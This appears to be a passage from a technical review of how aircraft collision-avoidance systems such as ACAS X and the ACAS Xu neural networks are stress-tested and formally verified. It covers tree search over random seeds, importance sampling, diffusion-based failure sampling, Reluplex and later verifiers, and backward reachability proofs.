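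Suppose that in each second an intruder holds its course with probability 0.9, starts to climb with probability 0.05 or starts to descend with probability 0.05. In one 40-second run, two unusual manoeuvres lead to a collision, and the logarithms of the probabilities add up to $38 \ln 0.9 + 2 \ln 0.05 \approx -10.0$. In another 40-second run, the collision takes five unusual manoeuvres, and the total is −18.7. Both runs receive the same $R_E$ at the end, but the tester ranks the first higher because it is $18^3$, or about 5,800, times as likely.

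The balance between the distance and likelihood terms depends on the unit of distance. If $d$ is in feet, passing one foot closer is worth as much as making the run 2.7 times as likely. The search will then accept very unlikely manoeuvres to reach a collision, and look for more likely ones only after it has found a collision. Lee and colleagues intended this order of priorities.

### Tree search with random seeds

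Lee and colleagues had the ACAS X prototype only as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so they could not save the state partway through a run and return to it. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random numbers. A random seed (a starting value for the random number generator) determines the disturbance at each step, so replaying the same list of seeds from the start recreates the same situation.

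Their search method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of the seeds it has tried:

1. Start at the initial state and follow the tree. At each point, choose the seed $x$ with the highest value of $Q(x) + c\sqrt{\ln N / N(x)}$, where $Q(x)$ is the average reward after that seed, $N$ is the number of visits to this point and $N(x)$ is the number of times the search has chosen the seed there. The square root favours seeds with few trials.
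2. Add a new random seed at a point whenever it has fewer than $0.5N^{0.85}$ of them. A point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds, so the search can try promising ones repeatedly.
3. On leaving the tree, add the new point to it and finish the run with random seeds, which produce disturbances as common as the encounter model predicts.
4. Add up the rewards, update the averages along the path and save the run if it is the best so far.

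For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues repeated this 2,000 times from each initial state. Other reinforcement-learning methods can replace the tree search, and researchers have used them to test self-driving cars.

### Near mid-air collisions in the ACAS X prototypes

The prototypes were versions of ACAS Xa, the ACAS X system for large aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They chose advisories from an optimised table. The results below therefore do not concern the ACAS Xu neural networks, which advise turns and imitate a different table.

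Lee and colleagues equipped every aircraft with the system and gave it noise-free sensors. Pilots always obeyed advisories, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. The search controlled turns and speed changes throughout, but controlled climbs and descents only until the pilot began to respond, after which the pilot followed the advisory.

The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 initial states with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. A near mid-air collision here means a separation below 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Given the same computing time on the two-aircraft encounters, plain simulation found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the initial states were already likely to lead to trouble and the search tried thousands of continuations of each. The search may also have missed failures from the other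 82 states.

Several of the two-aircraft failures came from bad timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. A later reversal of the advice did not separate them in time. In other runs, an aircraft turned or descended unusually fast, or a pilot flew against the advisory before obeying it. Sometimes an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues judged that ACAS X had too little time and distance to resolve those encounters, so the failures were not the system's fault. Earlier alerts might prevent some of them but would also cause more unnecessary alerts.

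The most useful discovery involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

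Lee and colleagues report a probability density for individual failures, such as 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for this one and 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for another three-aircraft encounter. These values help to rank failures from the same initial state, but they are harder to compare between initial states because the density covers only the disturbances, not how often aircraft get into the initial state. A failure with a fairly high density can therefore still be extremely unlikely if its initial state almost never occurs.

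### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds

Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and the other with the older TCAS. Both start from the same initial state and receive the same seeds. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are 1 when the ACAS X run and the TCAS run fail, and 0 otherwise, the total reward is

$$R_E(e_1 - e_2) - d_1(1-e_1) + d_2(1-e_2) + \sum_t \left(\log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t}\right).$$

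The tester's reward is highest when ACAS X fails, TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart and both runs are likely. Lee and colleagues added a strong penalty for runs in which pilots accelerate heavily against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those failures and wanted to see others.

The researchers drew 2,700 two-aircraft encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, which is built from radar data, and ran 3,000 search iterations on each, for a total of 8.1 million paired simulations. Each encounter took three hours of processor time. They kept the ten best runs from each search. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision under ACAS X, and these came from only ten initial states.

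In many of these failures, one aircraft turned while climbing or descending very fast. In one, an aircraft climbed at more than 80 ft/s while turning towards another that was flying almost straight. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, and here the delay left too little time. TCAS alerted both pilots earlier and prevented the collision. In another failure, both aircraft changed altitude at over 70 ft/s. They crossed while their pilots were responding to ACAS X, which then strengthened its advice even though the direction was now wrong. With TCAS, which issued no advisory, the aircraft passed safely.

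Lee and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, looking for encounters where TCAS fails and ACAS X succeeds. They found 39 such runs from 22 initial states. TCAS typically reversed its advice as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and in one case they crossed three times. The result agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but the sample is small, with ten initial states in the original search and 22 in the reverse, and runs from the same initial state are not independent.

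The comparison uses TCAS as a second policy to check whether a collision was avoidable. If TCAS succeeds, it probably was, but this isn't proof. Once the two systems give different advice, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulators, so TCAS may have succeeded partly because the pilots in its run behaved more helpfully.

### Estimating the rate from unlikely runs

A search for the most likely failure doesn't measure $F$, because many less likely failures may together contribute more to it. Importance sampling can estimate the rate with fewer runs than plain simulation. The tester draws runs from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then gives each failing run the weight $p/q$. Suppose a collision happens only after a one-in-a-million manoeuvre, and the tester makes that manoeuvre happen in a tenth of the runs. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001.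 If 100 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is $100 \times 0.00001 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million. This equals the manoeuvre's probability, because every run that contained it failed. The counts in the fuzzing studies can't be corrected this way, because the studies don't report how likely the fuzzer was to generate each test.

The difficulty is choosing $q$, because the estimate leaves out any kind of failure that $q$ never produces. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, introduce SPAIS, a method that trains a neural network to choose $q$. At each step, the network takes the current state and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance.

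One of the four systems Delecki and colleagues tested was an aircraft collision-avoidance policy that advises pilots to climb or descend. They ran it in a simulator built for vision-based detection of intruders, but the policy received the intruder's true position, so the test did not cover errors in image recognition. SPAIS controlled the intruder's vertical speed over 40 steps. In 10 million plain simulations, the policy failed at a rate of 2.23 × 10⁻⁵. The team then gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated this ten times.

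| Method | Average bias | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | +30% | 54% |
| Cross-entropy method | −18% | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning (PG-AIS) | −91% | 91% |
| SPAIS | −5% | 18% |

Plain simulation is unbiased in theory, so the +30% is due to chance. At this rate, 50,000 runs contain about one failure on average, and a third of such campaigns contain none. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts $q$ towards the worst runs so far, produced mostly intruders below the ownship and few above it. PG-AIS is the most worrying because its average estimate was less than a tenth of the true rate, which would have made the policy look far too safe.

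### Stress tests of a learned separation system

*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applied stress testing to DD-MARL, a controller trained by reinforcement learning that keeps aircraft apart by telling them to change speed. DD-MARL works at much larger distances than ACAS Xu. The tests ran in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, with 30 aircraft flying along two crossing routes.

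Guo and colleagues replaced one or more aircraft with adversaries that could slow down, hold their speed or accelerate. An adversary earned the full reward for coming within 3 nautical miles of another aircraft and a smaller reward for coming within 10. The reward has no term for likelihood, so despite its name the method does not search for the most likely failures. It more closely resembles the tests that replace teammates with antagonists.

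The table gives the average number of aircraft per 30-aircraft episode that came into conflict with another.

| Adversaries | Trained | Random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

Training the adversaries made one or two of them much more disruptive, but made almost no difference with five. Guo and colleagues did not check whether a better controller could have avoided the conflicts. In a more telling test, DD-MARL controlled every aircraft, so hostile flying cannot explain the conflicts. The test varied only the minimum and maximum airspeeds, and the worst combination found produced 5.4 conflicting aircraft per episode, compared with 2.6 for the worst found by random choice. How much these failures matter depends on how often such speed limits would apply.

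### Sampling from the distribution of failures

Adaptive stress testing tends to return variations on one failure. An engineer may prefer a sample of all failures, in which each kind appears as often as it would among real ones:

$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\,f(x)}{F}.$$

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model to produce such samples. Li and colleagues had used a diffusion model to propose initial states with new outcomes. The newer model, DiFS, generates the whole sequence of disturbances for a run and takes as input how close to failure the run should come. It is first trained on ordinary disturbances. The program then simulates the disturbances the model generates, keeps the runs closest to failure and trains the model on them. It repeats this with stricter thresholds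 until the threshold is actual failure.

The aircraft test of DiFS used an F-16 autopilot that pulls up to avoid the ground, so there was no intruder aircraft. DiFS added errors to six sensor readings at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 errors per run. Delecki and colleagues compared the failures it generated with 1,000 failures from plain simulation. Coverage is the share of those 1,000 failures that have a generated failure close by.

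| Method | Coverage | Share of generated runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 98% | 69% |
| Cross-entropy method | 34% | 42% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 0.2% | 41% |

Adaptive stress testing is expected to have low coverage because it aims to find one likely failure. The comparison is encouraging for DiFS, but it was possible only because the autopilot failed fairly often, about once in 9,000 runs. For a simulated lunar lander that failed about once in two million runs, the plain simulations took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. Checking the samples this way would not be feasible for much rarer failures. The training step also doesn't weight runs by their likelihood, so a good match on one system doesn't guarantee a match on another.

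Two follow-up papers from 2025 study cars and do not test aircraft controllers. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports a coverage of 0.80, and *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* uses generated failures to help a car plan its movements.

### When the encounter model is wrong

All these methods depend on $p$. Suppose a model assigns a probability of one in a million to a sudden climb that ends in a collision, and one in ten million to a sharp turn that does. A search for the most likely failure will return a climb. If the real traffic includes small drones that turn sharply a hundred times as often as the model assumes, collisions from turns are actually ten times as likely as collisions from climbs. The estimated failure rate is then 1.1 in a million when the true rate is 11 in a million, and running more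 simulations with the same $p$ would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Lee and colleagues found an error of this kind in their own model. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, which makes a sudden swerve towards another aircraft less likely. Their simulator left out the effect of these warnings, so it overstated how likely such swerves were. Katz and colleagues note that there may be too little data to build an accurate model for new types of aircraft, and that designers then have to rely on expert knowledge.

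A model can also assign the wrong probability to a whole run even when its probabilities for single steps are correct. If an intruder turns in 5% of all seconds, a model that draws each second independently gives a particular ten-second turn a probability of $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion. If an aircraft that has started turning continues with probability 0.9 each second, the probability is $0.05 \times 0.9^9$, or about 2%. A search using the independent model would therefore treat a common manoeuvre as practically impossible.

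Lee and colleagues quote results from the ACAS X programme that show how much the choice of encounters matters. The last column is the ACAS X rate divided by the TCAS rate.

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS near mid-air collisions | ACAS X near mid-air collisions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.80 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.83 |
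| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 0.46 |

The ACAS X rate differs by a factor of more than 100 between encounter sets, while the ratio between the systems' rates differs by less than a factor of two. Comparisons between systems therefore depend less on the encounter model than absolute rates do, though the size of the advantage still varies.

In the ACAS Xu tests by Pang and colleagues, the intruder flies straight and nothing is random, so a likelihood-based search would only need a distribution over initial states. Cooperative Navigation has no real traffic to model. If its simulator places the agents uniformly at random, every start is equally likely and the failures cannot be ranked by likelihood. Random testing would still measure the failure rate directly.

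A wrong probability model changes the weight of each run it allows, but not whether the run ends in a collision. Testers who save the initial state and disturbances of every run can therefore recompute the weights when they get better traffic data, without simulating the encounters again.

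## Formal verification of the ACAS Xu networks

Simulation checks one encounter at a time, so it can find a collision but can't show that a range of encounters has none. A formal proof covers every input in a stated region, such as all encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead. A program analyzes the network's arithmetic for the whole region at once and either proves that the output always meets a given condition or returns a counterexample, an input whose output violates the condition. This requires white-box access to the network.

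### Active and inactive neurons

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum $x$ of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU):

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

If a neuron's input $x$ is positive, the neuron is active and outputs $x$. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so once a program has fixed the case for every neuron, the network reduces to linear equations. Linear programming can then decide whether any input in the region breaks the condition.

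With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of cases, but a program can rule out most of them without checking each one. Suppose two values $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1. A neuron that computes $\max(0, a+b-3)$ is always inactive, because the sum never exceeds −1. A neuron that computes $\max(0, a-b)$ can be active or inactive, so the program may have to split the problem into $a \ge b$ and $a < b$. Each half has narrower ranges, which may settle the case for neurons in later layers.

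*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) combined this idea with the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programming. The program starts with values that may break some of the network's equations and repairs them step by step. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. The problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time is still exponential as far as anyone knows.

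### The ten properties

The Reluplex team checked ten properties that a sensible collision-avoidance network should have. Two of them show what such a property looks like:

- **Property 3** covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the ownship. The ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. The network must not advise "clear of conflict".
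- **Property 8** covers an intruder up to 60,760 ft away, behind the ownship and to its right, on nearly the same heading. Both aircraft fly at 600 to 1,200 ft/s, they will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds, and the last advisory was weak left. The network must advise either weak left or "clear of conflict".

The table gives the results for all ten. In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is the best.

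| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, flying away: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved | 3 |
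| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | unfinished | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 6 |

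Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. The finished checks took about ten days of computing in total.

The researchers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their last advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real error, because the network's output for that input did not match the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

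Katz, Barrett and colleagues also checked whether small input errors could change an advisory. They picked five encounters and allowed every input to one network to vary by up to a given amount. For three encounters, they proved that no variation of up to 0.1, in the units of the network's inputs, changed the advisory. For the other two, a variation of 0.05 was enough to change it. A noise test could have found these changes, but it could not have proved that the advisory stayed the same across the whole range tested for the first three.

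### Verification in 2026

Verifiers are now much faster. The yearly Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) still uses the ten properties, but runs the first four on all 45 networks, which makes 186 checks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved the property in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47, which settles every check that Reluplex left unfinished.

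Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 checks in the competition's list, which appear to be the same property on each network. Faster hardware explains part of the gap, but the methods have also changed. The leading tools calculate bounds on the neurons' values layer by layer on a graphics processor, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

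Errors in a verification tool can make its proofs unreliable. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and its developers could not guarantee that rounding errors never affected a result. In the 2026 competition, three of the thirteen tools received penalties on the ACAS Xu checks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. An early prototype received 46 penalties, and the other two tools received three and one. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of having tools also output their proofs, so that a separate program could check them.

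### Why a correct advisory does not rule out a collision

Property 3 doesn't guarantee that the network prevents head-on collisions, because it covers only encounters in which the aircraft are already too close. They are at most 1,800 ft apart and approach each other at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 ft sideways in that time, so aircraft at the same altitude will pass within 500 ft of each other whatever the network advises. Property 5 applies even later, when the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away at the same altitude, which already counts as a near mid-air collision.

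Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Each property concerns a single output, while a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. A network could give a reasonable advisory every second of an encounter, and the aircraft could still turn right, then left, and end up where it started.

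One remedy is to derive the properties from the aircraft's motion. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each advisory is safe to give and approximated the boundaries of these regions with straight lines. They then used Reluplex to check whether networks trained on a simplified policy ever gave an advisory outside its safe region, and found thousands of such cases. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) instead builds the restriction into the network, so that it cannot output an unsafe advisory. In a test with climb advisories, this did not reduce accuracy.

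### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the complete loop of networks and aircraft over the full range of speeds, with an intruder that flies straight. They worked backward from every possible near mid-air collision to determine how the aircraft could have got there.

Their method relies on quantisation, which here means rounding. Before each network run, the program rounds the positions, speeds and heading to the centre of a grid cell. All states in a cell then produce the same advisory, so a single run of the network covers the whole cell. The search works as follows:

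1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small sets. With cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, and with every previous advisory and both kinds of vertical motion, there are 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following a particular advisory. For a fixed advisory the equations of motion are linear, so this calculation is exact.
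3. Run the networks on the grid cells that these earlier states occupy. Discard every cell in which the networks would have issued a different advisory.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, no encounter can lead to that set of collisions.
5. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.
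6. Replay that encounter without rounding. If it no longer ends in a collision, use a finer grid and search again.

Because the encounters begin out of range, the ownship always has at least 25 seconds to react, even when both aircraft fly towards each other at top speed. There is therefore little doubt that a given start is solvable, which was uncertain in the fuzzing studies.

### The unsafe encounters

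The search usually took less than a minute to find a real collision path, one that still led to a collision when replayed without rounding. Bak and Tran describe four such encounters in detail.

In one case, an ownship flying at 140 ft/s meets an intruder flying at 1,113 ft/s. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but 58 seconds after the start the aircraft are only 309 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range would allow an earlier turn. The published starting state suggests a simpler remedy, which is to turn harder. At 140 ft/s, a continuous strong turn follows a circle about 5,400 ft across, and the intruder's path is about 6,200 ft away when the network first reacts. A strong turn held from that moment would have kept the ownship clear, so the fault lies with the advisories.

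The second encounter is more worrying because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, and the ownship, flying at 114 ft/s, is already moving out of its way. A straight-line calculation from the starting state shows that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart if neither had turned. The network turns the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 ft. Comparing overall collision rates with and without the system can obscure such cases, because the system may prevent more collisions than it causes.

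In the third, both aircraft are fast, at 964 and 1,198 ft/s, and start 75 seconds away from losing vertical separation. The network keeps advising right turns to the end, although stopping the turn a few seconds earlier would probably have avoided the near mid-air collision. The case is marginal, because the aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when vertical separation disappears, and the run would have passed with a threshold of 498 ft.

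The fourth has a slow intruder, at 390 ft/s, and lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. If they are right, an engineer could address it by giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle, which do not jump.

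### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also simulated encounters drawn at random from the same operating range. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, there was an average of 17 near mid-air collisions per 1.5 million simulations, or one in about 88,000. When they started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07, or one in about 21 million, because a near mid-air collision also required the aircraft to lose vertical separation at the right moment.

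Most failures in these simulations involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, every collision had an ownship flying at most 452 ft/s and an intruder flying at least 928 ft/s. The backward search found collisions at the same altitude with an ownship at 882 ft/s and with an intruder at 390 ft/s.

The rate of one in 88,000 is much lower than MDPFuzz's one in 1,190, but MDPFuzz's starting distances are unknown. Running a fuzzer from the same distant encounters would give a fairer comparison, and the fuzzer could probably improve on random simulation by mutating the near misses.

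### Proofs under narrower conditions

Since many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Using a finer grid, they proved that the system had no near mid-air collisions in this range. The proof covered 3.7 million sets of collision states and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, where the search found the third encounter described above.

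This proof applies to the version of the system that rounds its inputs. The original networks could still give a different advisory somewhere inside a cell, so the guarantee holds for an aircraft only if its system also rounds the inputs. Bak and Tran consider this a practical option for certification, although it makes performance slightly worse.

Julian and Kochenderfer worked forwards and without rounding. They divided the possible encounters into cells and used verification tools to find every advisory a network might issue in each cell. From these advisories and limits on how the aircraft can move, they calculated all the cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until the encounter was over. The result may include cells that the aircraft can't really reach, so a near mid-air collision in it may be an artefact of the approximation. If the result contains no such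 collision, the real system has none either, as long as the aircraft stay within the assumed limits.

Julian and Kochenderfer applied this method to two simplified systems of their own, HorizontalCAS for turns and VerticalCAS for climbs and descents, and proved that both could be safe. The method can account for pilot delay, sensor error and inexact manoeuvres, whereas Bak and Tran's proof assumes there are none. When allowing the aircraft a wider range of motion led to potentially unsafe encounters, Julian and Kochenderfer showed that designers could restore the guarantee by adding penalties to the advisories' scores during operation or by making the system alert more readily.

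The horizontal system was much easier to analyse than the ACAS Xu networks. Its networks had five hidden layers of 25 neurons, and the aircraft flew at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. The analysis still took 227 processor hours. Bak and Tran checked the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds in 61 seconds. If all 128 of their virtual processors were busy throughout, that was about two processor hours, roughly a hundredth of the processor time used for the horizontal system.

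A proof can also give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this for VerticalCAS, using a model in which the aircraft move partly at random.

### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

Another approach uses the network in states where it agrees with the original table and keeps the table's entries for the rest, so the combined system gives the same advice as the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* examines such hybrids, in which the stored entries serve as the safety net.

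This could save memory, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the network disagrees with the table at 2% of the table's 120 million points, about the share that Julian and colleagues measured for their first network. The system would then need to store 2.4 million entries. At 24 bytes each (five four-byte scores and four bytes to identify the point), they would take up about 58 megabytes, less than half of what the older avionics could hold. The saving would be much smaller if the network disagreed with the table as often as Boniol and colleagues found for turn advisories.

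The table has one entry for the whole area around each grid point, so comparing the network with the table only at the grid points is not enough. A verification tool has to prove that the two agree throughout the area, and the system has to keep the table's entry wherever the tool can't prove this. The hybrid also inherits any mistakes in the table.

### Where proof is practical

For an engineer, the main advantage of proof over fuzzing is that a proof can be finished. A fuzzer that has found no failure in twelve hours may have missed a small dangerous region, whereas a completed proof rules one out. However, the proof applies only to the model. Bak and Tran's guarantee does not cover an intruder that turns, which an engineer could test with a fuzzer by adding a few lines to the simulator.

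A network's size alone no longer prevents verifying a single output. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But those properties concern limited changes to individual images. A proof about collisions must cover a wide range of situations and many consecutive decisions, and the number of grid cells needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

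Bak and Tran needed only five variables for their grid: two for relative position, one for heading and two for speed. Cooperative Navigation needs 18 to describe the positions and velocities of three agents and the positions of three landmarks. With ten values for each variable, the grid would have $10^{18}$ cells, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 32 years to check them all. A practical proof for this task would have to use symmetry, treat many cells together or cover a much smaller set of starting positions.
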